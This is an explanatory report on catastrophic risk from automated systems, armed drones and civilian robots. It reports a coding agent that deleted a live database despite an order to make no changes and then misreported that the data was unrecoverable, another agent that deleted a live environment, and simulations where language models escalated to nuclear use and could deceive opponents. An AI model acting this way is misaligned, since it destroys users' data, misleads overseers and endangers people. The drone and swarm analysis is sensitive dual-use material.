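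AI agents have also damaged live computer systems. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted an entrepreneur's live database after he told it to make no changes, then wrongly told him he could not recover the data. In December 2025 Amazon's coding tool Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live computing environment, which interrupted one of Amazon's cloud services in part of China for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times. Amazon blamed user error, saying the engineer had broader permissions than he should have had. That does not rule out a fault in the AI, which made a bad choice that it had permission to carry out. Both incidents were small, and neither agent needed much ability to cause them.

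### Does catastrophe need a planning agent?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (2025) discusses AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans to achieve goals, and understand how gaining power would help them. But an AI might not need all three itself, because people can supply the planning and the strategic understanding. For example, an intelligence agency might have a system that is superb at hacking and manipulation but never sets itself a goal. Its staff could decide what to attack, when to hide and how to respond to countermeasures. Stuxnet had no goals of its own, and people spent years planning it.

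The agency and its AI together have all three of Carlsmith's properties, but it still matters that the agency does the planning rather than the AI. A system without its own goals could be built years before a fully independent one. Governments can also detect and punish people by familiar means, such as following money and intercepting messages. And a human group can direct only so many systems at once, a limit that would not apply to independent agents.

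The hacking system in this example still needs great ability. The 737 MAX's software needed far less, because its designers had done their planning years earlier and nobody intended the crashes. The main difference is that a fault does not adapt. A planning agent may look for another way to reach its goal when operators try to stop it, whereas a stuck alarm program stays stuck until someone restarts it properly. Accidents therefore usually end once people understand them, which seriously limits the harm an unintelligent system can do, unless that harm is very fast or irreversible.

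### Why most failures stay local

People who are less worried about automated control point to certification, redundancy and human fallback, which have a good record. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year with very few fatal crashes. In the 2003 blackout, most of the eastern grid stayed on, and the relays that spread the outage also kept lines and generators from burning out, so power came back in days rather than months. In many plants, the equipment goes to a safe state if the controller fails.

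Human operators are a less dependable backup for automated systems than they seem. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to handle the hardest situations while taking away the practice they need. People also tend to trust a computer that is usually right, so an operator who has approved a thousand good recommendations may approve the next one without checking it carefully.

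A backup is most useful when it would fail for different reasons from the original. On 28 August 2023, the British air traffic system received a flight plan that contained two places with the same abbreviated name. The software could not interpret the plan and shut down for safety. The backup ran the same software and received the same plan, so it shut down too. Both had shut down within about 20 seconds. The failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers, but controllers kept the aircraft in the air safe by reducing the number of flights and processing plans by hand.

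This was a *common-mode failure*, in which the same fault strikes many machines at once because they share software, a supplier or a design. Suppose a plant has two controllers, and each fails one time in 1,000 when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail only one time in a million. But if just 5% of failures come from a shared cause, both fail about one time in 20,000, or 50 times as often. Adding a third identical controller would hardly help, because most of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

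Using different software for the backup helps, but less than it would if the two programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) had students independently write 27 versions of the same program and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, presumably because some cases were hard for everyone. Language models may share errors in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A plant that used one company's model to check another's would therefore get less protection than the models' separate safety records suggest.

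A long record of safe operation can also hide a common-mode fault. The table below compares two invented fleets of 10,000 machines. In one, each machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each day, independently of the others. In the other, a shared fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of stopping every machine.

| | Independent faults | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
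| Failures on a typical day | About 10 | 0 |
| Failures on the worst day in about three years | About 20 | Probably 10,000 |

Both fleets have the same average number of failures, but the one with the shared fault would seem to work perfectly almost every day. If emergency services can cope with 50 failures at once, they will probably never have trouble with the other fleet, but the one with the shared fault will overwhelm them the first time anything goes wrong.

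Running more machines doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a company runs 10,000 machines for a year without a failure, which gives it 3.65 million machine-days of evidence. By a standard statistical rule, it can be 95% confident that the chance of an independent failure is below about one in a million per machine per day. But a faulty update would reach the whole fleet, so for that kind of fault each update counts as one trial. If the company sent out 50 updates that year, the same rule shows only that the chance of a disastrous update is below about 6%. The company would learn more by sending each update to a few machines first, and it could limit the damage by running different software on part of the fleet.

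### Nuclear warning and command

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because people have already built the weapons, chosen the targets and planned the attack. A system with authority to launch them could kill an enormous number of people with very little ability of its own. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people, according to *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023). That is far above any threshold for mass harm, whether or not nuclear war could cause extinction.

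On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Its satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the system misidentified as the glow of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that America would start a war with only five missiles, and ground radar detected no missiles. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had not been sure.

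Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have questioned the warning, so war might not have followed even if he had reported the attack as real. But if the Soviet Union had connected the warning system directly to its missiles, a mistake about clouds would have been enough to start one. Petrov judged the warning using general knowledge of how a real attack would look, which the software lacked.

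The Soviet Union later built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", that came closer to automatic launch. Leaders could switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, it could launch the Soviet arsenal with only a small number of human operators involved. Requiring several separate conditions protects against a single bad sensor, but less well against a fault that affects several sensors and communications at once.

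Few states today seem interested in fully automating a nuclear launch, according to Maas and colleagues. Some American commentators have called for an AI version of Dead Hand, but senior defence officials have rejected the idea. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. Outsiders cannot verify any of these statements, and Russia has not made an equally clear public promise.

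Such promises cover the final decision better than the information behind it. An American president might have ten minutes or less to respond to a warning of nuclear attack. If an AI has already filtered the satellite data, judged the attack to be real and ranked the options, the president still decides but has little time to find a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI could shorten response times and recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people actually use AI systems connected with nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues note that AI outside nuclear command could also add to the risk, for example through intelligence software or the power supply. Even a false belief about what an enemy's AI can do might push leaders to act too soon.

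### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested how five language models, all now obsolete, behaved as leaders in invented conflicts. In each simulation, one model played all eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and some occasionally used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

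*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, describes a newer experiment in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other as the leaders of nuclear-armed states. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then acted. It could lie about its intentions. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear exchanges were much rarer. No model surrendered or chose to make a major concession.

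GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. A model that looks cautious in one test may therefore behave very differently under pressure. Payne also built accidents into the simulation, so a move sometimes had a more severe effect than the model intended.

A common objection is that these games are unrealistic. The countries are fictional, nobody can die, and a model may treat the exercise as a story or a contest in which nuclear weapons are one of the available moves. The designers also decide which moves exist and what counts as winning. People sometimes use nuclear weapons in war games too, so a model's high rate of use means little without a human comparison. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with more than 100 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models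 and the experts broadly agreed on many choices but differed on others, and the models' choices depended on how the researchers set up the simulation.

The objection is a good reason not to treat Payne's 95% as a forecast. But an AI adviser in a real crisis would also receive its information as text, and its users would want similar advice in similar situations. The experiments give little reason to expect that consistency. No government proposes to let a chatbot launch missiles, so the more realistic danger is that leaders follow bad advice.

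In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND consider six routes to war, including unintended military action by an AI and advice that is wrong or too aggressive. They think neither of these two is likely to start a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight provide further protection. Several false alarms during the Cold War did not lead to war, which partly supports their view. But human oversight worked in 1983 because Petrov had another source of information and enough time to doubt the computer. A state that wants to keep that protection has to preserve both, for instance by keeping a warning system that does not rely on the same AI.

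## Armed drones in large numbers

Armed drones are designed to kill people, unlike the automated systems described so far, which killed people when something went wrong. They are a form of embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts through a machine, and they need little intelligence. Whether they could cause mass harm therefore depends mainly on how many someone can build and launch, how many get past the defences, and whether each one needs a human pilot.

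### What a drone needs from AI

An attack drone has to navigate and recognise its target. To navigate, it must stay in the air, avoid obstacles and track its position, even when an enemy jams the satellite signals it normally relies on. To recognise a target, it must find a person or vehicle in the camera's picture and follow it as it moves. Drones that work together must also coordinate so that they don't collide or all attack the same thing.

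These are narrow skills, and civilian products already have most of them. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, points out in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022) that commercial drones can fly through dense obstacles and lock onto a particular person. In *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence* (2023), Weber compares the autonomy of such drones to a torpedo's target-seeking mechanism. A drone swarm cannot set its own goals, because people have programmed in what counts as a target. Weber thinks films about evil superintelligences have distracted people from this. She quotes a complaint by Russell and others that senior defence officials dismissed the risk because their experts thought "the Skynet thing", the machine uprising in the *Terminator* films, was unlikely.

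Coordinating armed drones is harder than drone light shows suggest. The chip company Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 by 2018, and Russell says displays of more than 3,000 were becoming routine in 2022. But a central computer controls these displays, and the drones don't come under fire. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), the weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn distinguishes a true *swarm*, in which drones change their behavior in response to messages from each other, from *drones en masse*, which people coordinate or program in advance. Ordinary drones can easily fly en masse, but making them into a swarm is a significant technical challenge, especially for groups without a government's resources. Most attacks that newspapers call swarms probably use drones en masse.

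### Who chooses the target

| Type of control | What a person does | What the software does | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Chooses the target and flies the whole attack | Keeps the drone steady | Very common |
| Automatic final approach | Chooses the target and flies most of the way | Follows the target at the end | In regular use in Ukraine |
| Full autonomy | Switches the weapon on | Finds, chooses and attacks a target | A few reported cases |

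Long-range drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed are a separate case. Most fly by themselves to coordinates entered before launch, so a person has chosen the target.

The evidence that armed drones have operated with full autonomy is patchy. In 2021 a United Nations panel suggested that autonomous drones had hunted fighters in Libya the year before. Russell repeats the claim, but Weber says nobody ever confirmed it. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker announced that its drones were attacking without human oversight. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, says armies are now deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports a more cautious claim from activists in November, that such drones have struck in a few instances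 but no army has used them widely.

Public information often does not show how far people were involved in a particular attack, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Footage of a strike looks much the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target, and a company selling drones has an incentive to exaggerate what its products can do.

Human supervision can also be mostly nominal. Lawyers and soldiers distinguish a person *in* the loop, who must choose each target, from a person *on* the loop, who watches the system and can step in. Viveros Álvarez, in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that nobody could meaningfully control a swarm of thousands of drones, because one person cannot follow that many at once. If she is right, a supervised swarm of that size would in practice be close to a fully autonomous one.

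### The case for calling swarms weapons of mass destruction

In a study for a US Air Force research centre, Kallenborn argues that armed swarms are weapons of mass destruction if they are fully autonomous, meaning that they both move and choose targets by themselves. American government bodies alone have used at least twenty definitions of a weapon of mass destruction, so he asks instead why people treat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons differently from others. He considers three reasons: these weapons can do enormous harm, they cannot spare civilians, and they kill by unusual means such as disease or radiation. He concludes that autonomous swarms share the first two features but not the third, since they carry ordinary weapons.

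The argument is that harm grows with the number of drones, so a large enough swarm could exceed any chosen threshold of deaths. Kallenborn accepts that swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction, and that their effect depends heavily on the defences they face.

On its own, this argument is too broad, because enough rifles could also exceed any threshold. Kallenborn himself rejects the UN's 1946 definition partly because, on his reading, it would cover handguns. But every rifle needs someone to fire it, and an army of 10,000 is difficult to recruit, pay and keep secret. The argument about scale therefore depends on removing the human operator. Russell makes this point most clearly, arguing that a small terrorist group can use only a few remotely piloted weapons but could use a very large number of autonomous ones because they need no pilots.

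Russell thinks that small numbers of autonomous drones would change little. They might raise the civilian toll of an atrocity from tens to hundreds, much as piloted drones could, though assassination might become harder to prevent. He is far more worried about swarms that could cause tens of thousands of casualties and eventually millions. He made the same argument in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which tiny drones hunt down politicians and students.

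The claim that swarms cannot spare civilians depends on how well they can recognise targets. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Kallenborn argues that a weapon would have to tell a rifle from a rake even when the object is partly hidden, and that doing this reliably might take near-human intelligence. A man with a rifle may be a farmer, and an enemy soldier may be too badly wounded to fight. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has replied that robots could eventually do better than soldiers, partly because they feel no fear or anger and can take the risk of holding their fire. Kallenborn answers that several of these advantages require more judgement than robots yet have.

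Image recognition has improved much since 2020, so the example of the rifle and the rake is weaker than it was. It is still difficult to judge whether someone is a farmer, or whether someone is trying to surrender, because this depends on context as well as the image. Kallenborn accepts that the problem is smaller in places with few civilians, such as the open ocean.

However, human control does not guarantee that drones spare civilians. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity around the Ukrainian city of Kherson by deliberately attacking civilians with drones. The attacks had killed almost 150 people, and the pilots could see whom they were attacking on live video. Poor target recognition hardly limits an army that wants to kill civilians, though it matters for one trying to obey the law.

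*Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, a 2026 essay, argues that armies still use human pilots mainly because battlefields are confusing. A drone there has to tell friend from enemy, see through camouflage and decoys, and find the weak points of armoured vehicles. An attacker who doesn't care which people die can skip nearly all of this. Drones can already find their way around buildings and detect people, so on this view massacring civilians takes much less ability than fighting soldiers. The essay predicts that indiscriminate autonomous drones will become cheap within a few years, if they are not already.

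The comparison with the battlefield is convincing, but the essay's argument does not fully support its title. According to the essay, someone still has to combine the separate skills in one small, cheap machine, and the indoor drones it cites typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. Combining these skills could take a lot of work. A drone that succeeds in a demonstration may fail often in smoke, rain or an unfamiliar street, and an attacker with thousands of drones could not correct them one by one.

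### What the current wars show

Drones already cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. The 2026 essay puts their share at 80%. Roman Kostenko, a senior member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, told the *New York Times* in March 2025 that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the British think tank the Royal United Services Institute, attributed 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to short-range drones in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025). These estimates rely heavily on Ukrainian sources and do not all measure the same thing, but in each one drones account for more of the losses than all other weapons combined.

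Watling and Reynolds nevertheless found that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, consistent with the essay's figure of 75% for drones in general. Armies accept this failure rate because the drones cost only about $500 each.

Modest AI seems to make drone attacks much more likely to succeed. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that automating the final approach can raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. That would have the same effect as building several times as many drones. The figures probably describe good conditions, since they come largely from people who make and use the systems. Bondar also found that Ukraine was still far from full autonomy and that people still made the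 decisions to attack.

Ukraine's defence ministry said the country's manufacturers delivered more than 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024, and it planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Governments can therefore make drones by the million, but Ukraine did so with a wartime budget, hundreds of companies and imported parts, and it has to train pilots to fly them.

UN monitors attributed 395 civilian deaths and 2,635 injuries in Ukraine to short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. Most civilian deaths in the war have had other causes. These figures are small given how many drones both sides used, but the pilots were mostly aiming at soldiers, so the figures do not measure how many civilians the same drones could have killed.

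Large raids by long-range drones are better evidence of what numbers alone can do, and they show that hundreds of drones can attack in one night without causing hundreds of deaths. The Ukrainian air force said that Russia launched 810 drones at Ukraine on the night of 6–7 September 2025, and that it shot down or disabled 747 of them. The raid killed fewer than ten people. However, many of the drones were decoys, and the rest were mostly heading for fixed places rather than looking for people, so a swarm that hunted people might kill far more.

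Drone attacks in the Middle East have had mixed results. When Iran sent about 170 drones towards Israel in April 2024, the Israeli military said none reached the country. Israel had hours of warning, strong air defences, and help from the United States, Britain, France and Jordan. That October, one drone from Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, got through and hit a base, killing four soldiers and wounding about 60 other people.

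The worst attack of this kind was on 5 October 2023, when armed drones hit a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria. The government counted 89 dead and 277 injured. Nobody claimed responsibility, and there is no public evidence that the drones chose their own targets. The attack exceeded the threshold of fifty deaths or serious injuries in California's law, without a swarm and apparently without much AI.

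### Could an attacker really use thousands at once?

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former soldier, gave the best-known reply to *Slaughterbots* in December 2017. According to Mind Matters (2018), he accepted that the technology existed but said the film also assumed that governments would mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that nobody would have an effective defence, that governments would fail to keep the drones from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. He thought these four assumptions ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful".

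The assumption about production now looks less fanciful, although Ukraine's drones are larger than those in the film and armies build them to fight other armies. Logistics are still a serious obstacle, because someone has to store the drones, keep them charged, move them within range and launch them before the authorities notice. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service used 117 drones to damage Russian bombers at several distant airbases. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation had taken more than a year and a half to prepare and that each drone had its own pilot. Autonomous drones would have required fewer pilots, but most of the other work would still have been necessary.

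The main disagreement is about defence against drones. Kallenborn cites a count of 537 products for stopping drones, far more than exist for protecting people from a nuclear or biological attack. The most important defence in Ukraine has been jamming, which cuts the radio link between pilot and drone. The 2026 essay argues that jamming is becoming less effective. Some drones now trail a long fibre-optic cable that nobody can jam, and a fully autonomous drone needs no link to a pilot.

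That leaves physical defences, such as guns, nets, interceptor drones and microwave weapons that disable electronics. According to the essay, these can protect a particular place but not a whole city, and defenders often spend far more than attackers. Its example is the Strait of Hormuz, where the United States has spent millions of dollars to stop Shahed drones that cost tens of thousands. Ukraine has partly solved the cost problem with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each.

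A defender doesn't have to stop every drone to prevent a catastrophe, though the essay is right that no city could protect every street. Police and intelligence services can look for stockpiles, and armed forces can attack the launch sites. People can also stay indoors, but this protects them much less if drones can follow them inside, and nobody has tested how reliably drones navigate indoors in a large attack.

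Small attack drones are cheap by military standards, even if it takes several to kill or wound one person. The British defence ministry estimated that Russia had about 430,000 soldiers killed or wounded in 2024. If drones caused 70% of those casualties, and the only drones involved were the 1.5 million small attack drones that Ukraine received that year, each casualty would have taken about five drones, or $2,500. One modern artillery shell can cost more than that. The estimate is rough, since many of the drones were aimed at vehicles and Ukraine used other kinds of drone too.

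At the same rate, a million casualties would require about five million drones, roughly what Ukraine planned to buy in 2025. Far fewer might be enough against unprotected civilians, who would be easier to hit than soldiers in trenches, at least until they found shelter. But the estimate suggests that Russell's millions of casualties would require production on the scale of a national industry, while his tens of thousands might not.

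Attackers planning a smaller attack can use simpler weapons than drones. A man with a lorry killed 86 people in Nice in 2016. Scharre wrote in IEEE Spectrum that terrorists in rich countries use cars, guns and homemade explosives because these are easier to get. He thought small drone attacks were a real threat but mass destruction by terrorists with tiny drones was "not realistic".

Nobody is known to have carried out a mass-casualty attack with a true swarm. Kallenborn could find no use of one in combat by 2020. According to Viveros Álvarez, in May 2021 Israel became the first country to use one openly. The drones located Hamas fighters so that missiles could strike them, but did not attack by themselves.

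The lack of past swarm attacks seems to be weak evidence about the future, because the necessary parts have only recently become cheap. But some governments and armed groups have been killing civilians with human-piloted drones for years. They may see little need for autonomy until they want to kill more people at once than their pilots can.

### Who could do it

A state with a large drone industry is the most plausible attacker, since it has the factories, the money and somewhere to launch from. But it also has other weapons and an enemy that can retaliate. Kallenborn thinks swarms would be a poor deterrent compared with nuclear weapons, because a threat has to be reliable and there are so many defences against drones. The 2026 essay disagrees. It argues that the United States and China would gain little, but that a weaker state without nuclear weapons might want a swarm that could besiege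 a city, because it would cause more predictable harm than a disease and more extensive harm than a chemical weapon. Kallenborn's view seems more plausible until someone shows that autonomous drones can get through prepared defences.

States also supply proxies with drones and expertise. Russell cites reports that Iran's Quds Force has trained militants to adapt commercial drones for military use. Such help could spare a proxy from building its own industry, and its sponsor might hope to escape blame. But sponsors have reasons to limit what they hand over. A group with thousands of autonomous weapons might use them against the wrong target, and investigators can learn a lot from crashed drones.

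Small groups can already do some harm with armed drones. The Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul. Syrian rebels sent 13 crude drones against two Russian bases in 2018, and Russia says it stopped them all. Such groups use tens of drones at a time, controlled by people or set to fly to a fixed place. A group that wanted thousands would have to buy or make them without attracting attention, or take over other people's drones.

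So far, cheap hardware has done more than AI to make drone attacks easier. The attacks on Homs, Mosul and the Russian bases apparently needed little beyond ordinary drones and people willing to use them. AI becomes important when an attacker faces heavy jamming or has more drones than pilots. The extra equipment is no longer expensive. The 2026 essay puts the price of a module that guides a small drone through its final approach at about $500. Language models may also help a small group write or adapt the software, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

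A system of modest ability could therefore run each drone in a very large attack, as long as its owner did not care whom it killed. The owner would still need the drones and a way to use them together. This route has a low ability floor but requires very high access, and for now only states, or groups that states supply, are likely to have it.

Russell thinks it is impossible to stop the software from spreading, so he would control the machines instead. He wants drone makers to check who their customers are, limit where the drones can fly, and include a way to disable them remotely. He also wants militaries to design remotely piloted weapons so that a software update cannot make them autonomous. These measures would do little about drones that people build from general-purpose electronic parts, but someone buying such parts in huge quantities might attract attention.

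### The UN talks

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them, whatever weapon they use. Governments disagree about whether to add rules specific to autonomous weapons. They have discussed this for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

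Expectations rose before the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a binding agreement by the end of the year. On 4 September a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed that the conference start them.

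The conference did not agree to that. It ended early on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, so a binding treaty is still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's objections about procedure had already forced several meetings to be cancelled that week.

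Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it positively or negatively. The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC (2026)). It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

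A ban on weapons that target people would cover the swarms that worry Kallenborn and Russell, but inspectors would struggle to enforce it. Kallenborn notes that full autonomy exists mainly in code, so a permitted drone and a banned one could look identical. Terrorists would ignore a treaty, but it could still reduce the number of these weapons that states build, sell and give to their proxies. A small group would probably get a large supply through such sales or gifts.

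## Robots and vehicles in civilian use

Some civilian robots and driverless cars are heavy and fast enough to kill, and many run the same software. An attacker would not have to build them, as they would a drone swarm, because they are already in homes and warehouses and on streets. The danger depends on what the machines can physically do, how many there are, and how much intelligence it would take to turn them against people.

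### From an instruction to a movement

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety research on embodied AI, divides a robot into four layers. The bottom layer consists of sensors, motors and batteries. Above it, an operating system passes signals between this hardware and the other programs. The third layer interprets the scene, makes plans and chooses movements. The top layer consists of remote servers that send updates and may run models too large for the robot.

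Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put a plate on the stove. A language model may break the job into steps. A *vision-language-action model* then guides the arm to the plate. This is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Simple controllers keep each joint on course with many small corrections a second.

A language model is too slow to make those corrections itself. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second. Current language models produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. They can still tell a robot where to go if another program controls its legs.

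Engineers tailor most robots' software to one type of machine. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, suggests that a general model such as Claude could instead operate many kinds of robot over the internet, as it already operates computers. The robot would need software that let the model read its sensors and command its motors, but no new sensors or chips. Isola concedes that purpose-built controllers still perform much better. He expects the main change to be how fast AI spreads, since a machine without AI today could get it in a software update tomorrow. He also warns that hackers might exploit the same connection.

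Isola cites experiments by Berman and colleagues in which language models with no special robotics training controlled several robots, mostly in simulation. The results show that the models still need much improvement at this task.

| Test | Best result by a language model |
|---|---|
| Moving a robot arm directly to complete kitchen tasks | Completed 5.5% of attempts |
| Ten of those tasks, with a tool that reports the object and distance at a chosen point | Completed 32%, up from 6% without the tool |
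| Steering a robot dog through eleven navigation tasks, with a separate program to make it walk | 54 points out of 100 |
| Getting a fallen humanoid robot to stand | Never succeeded |
| Taking a real robot dog once around an office corridor | Never succeeded |

Some models completed none of the kitchen tasks. In tests with the real robot dog, one model saw its target reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until staff stopped it. The largest gains came from better access. One small tool raised the best model's success rate fivefold, so Berman and colleagues warn that testing a model alone will understate what it can do with a good controller.

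However, the language models made a vision-language-action model worse at tasks it already knew, mainly by overriding its good suggestions. The strongest language models sometimes succeeded on three new tasks that the vision-language-action model could not do alone.

Newer models may do better than these. Isola thinks the old limits are starting to disappear with Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra, which Berman and colleagues did not test. He also cites work by the start-up Robocurve. Its founders claim in Y Combinator's *Robocurve* that Fable 5 controlled real robot arms on simple tasks and sometimes beat the best open-source robot models. They gave no success rates with that claim, so it is hard to assess.

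Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes a test in which Andon Labs, an AI testing company, had Fable 5 and other models write software for a small drone to find and follow a person in an office. Andon Labs compared the results with a baseline that its staff had produced using AI coding tools. Fable 5 matched the baseline on four of the task's five parts in its best runs, but on only three on average. With the real drone, it followed a person better than the baseline did, but it mistook a wall for a doorway and could not fly between rooms by itself.

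### Hands, wheels and batteries

Robots are much better at moving around than at handling objects. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, found that delivery robots, driverless taxis and mining trucks already work commercially. Most robotic handling is still confined to the laboratory, apart from simple jobs such as picking goods in a warehouse. Grasping a glass requires more precision than crossing a room, where a robot can be ten centimetres off course.

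Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people to do a task, and few demonstrations show them coping with unfamiliar objects or rooms. The need to recharge also limits them. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground.

Robots' dexterity is improving faster than some specialists expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist who had set household challenges for robots said he had "wildly underestimated" what they could do with cameras alone. He had assumed that a robot would need a sense of touch to put a key in a lock, but robots learned to do it without one after people guided them through the task hundreds of times. However, the company that achieved this, Physical Intelligence, succeeded in only about 52% of its attempts at these challenges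 on average, according to Rivière and Denain.

The civilian machines that could do the most damage, such as cars, are also the ones that already work best. A humanoid robot that drops half of what it picks up would be bad at killing someone, but a car only has to hit them. A two-tonne car at 50 kilometres an hour has about 190,000 joules of kinetic energy, more than 2,500 times the roughly 70 joules of a 35-kilogram humanoid walking at two metres a second.

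### How many machines there are

There is no complete count of civilian robots, so the table uses several sources. The figure for industrial robots comes from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, and the one for farm drones comes from DJI, which makes them. The lower estimate for humanoids is from Omdia and the higher one is from IDC, both market research firms. Waymo announced the earlier figure for its fleet in May 2025, and the later one comes from a safety recall that December.

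| Machines | Number | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | About 4.7 million in use in 2024 | 9% in a year |
| DJI farm drones | About 400,000 in use at the end of 2024 | 90% since 2020 |
| Humanoid robots | 13,000 to 18,000 shipped in 2025 | About sixfold in a year, on the higher estimate |
| Waymo's driverless cars | About 3,000 in December 2025 | Doubled in seven months |

The fastest-growing fleets are presumably larger now. Another sixfold rise in humanoid shipments in 2026 would add roughly 110,000 robots, still far fewer than there are farm drones. Growth may slow, because most robots are not yet worth their cost. Anthropic estimates that robots can do three quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but can compete with people on cost for just 0.3% of them.

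Industrial robots are the largest group in the table but among the least useful to an attacker, because most follow a fixed script and are bolted in place. Farm drones can move, and the larger models carry tens of kilograms, but they spend most of their time in fields.

Ordinary cars with driver-assistance software greatly outnumber driverless ones. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to change how its Autopilot system monitors drivers, and did so mostly by sending an update over the internet. A single bad update sent the same way could reach a similar number of cars. Drivers in these cars can still brake and steer, which a passenger in a driverless taxi usually can't.

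### RAND's case for a robot catastrophe

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, argue that robots could become a new kind of insider threat. Insiders are dangerous because an organisation has already given them access, and a cleaning or delivery robot has much the same access. A hack or a malicious software update could turn such a robot against the people around it, and a flaw shared by many robots could allow this to happen to all of them at once.

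The RAND researchers set out the possible harms by type of attacker.

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Stalking leaders and their families | A continuing campaign | An insurgency that uses people, AI and robots | General warfare |
| Organised group | Threats against rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
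| Individual | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |

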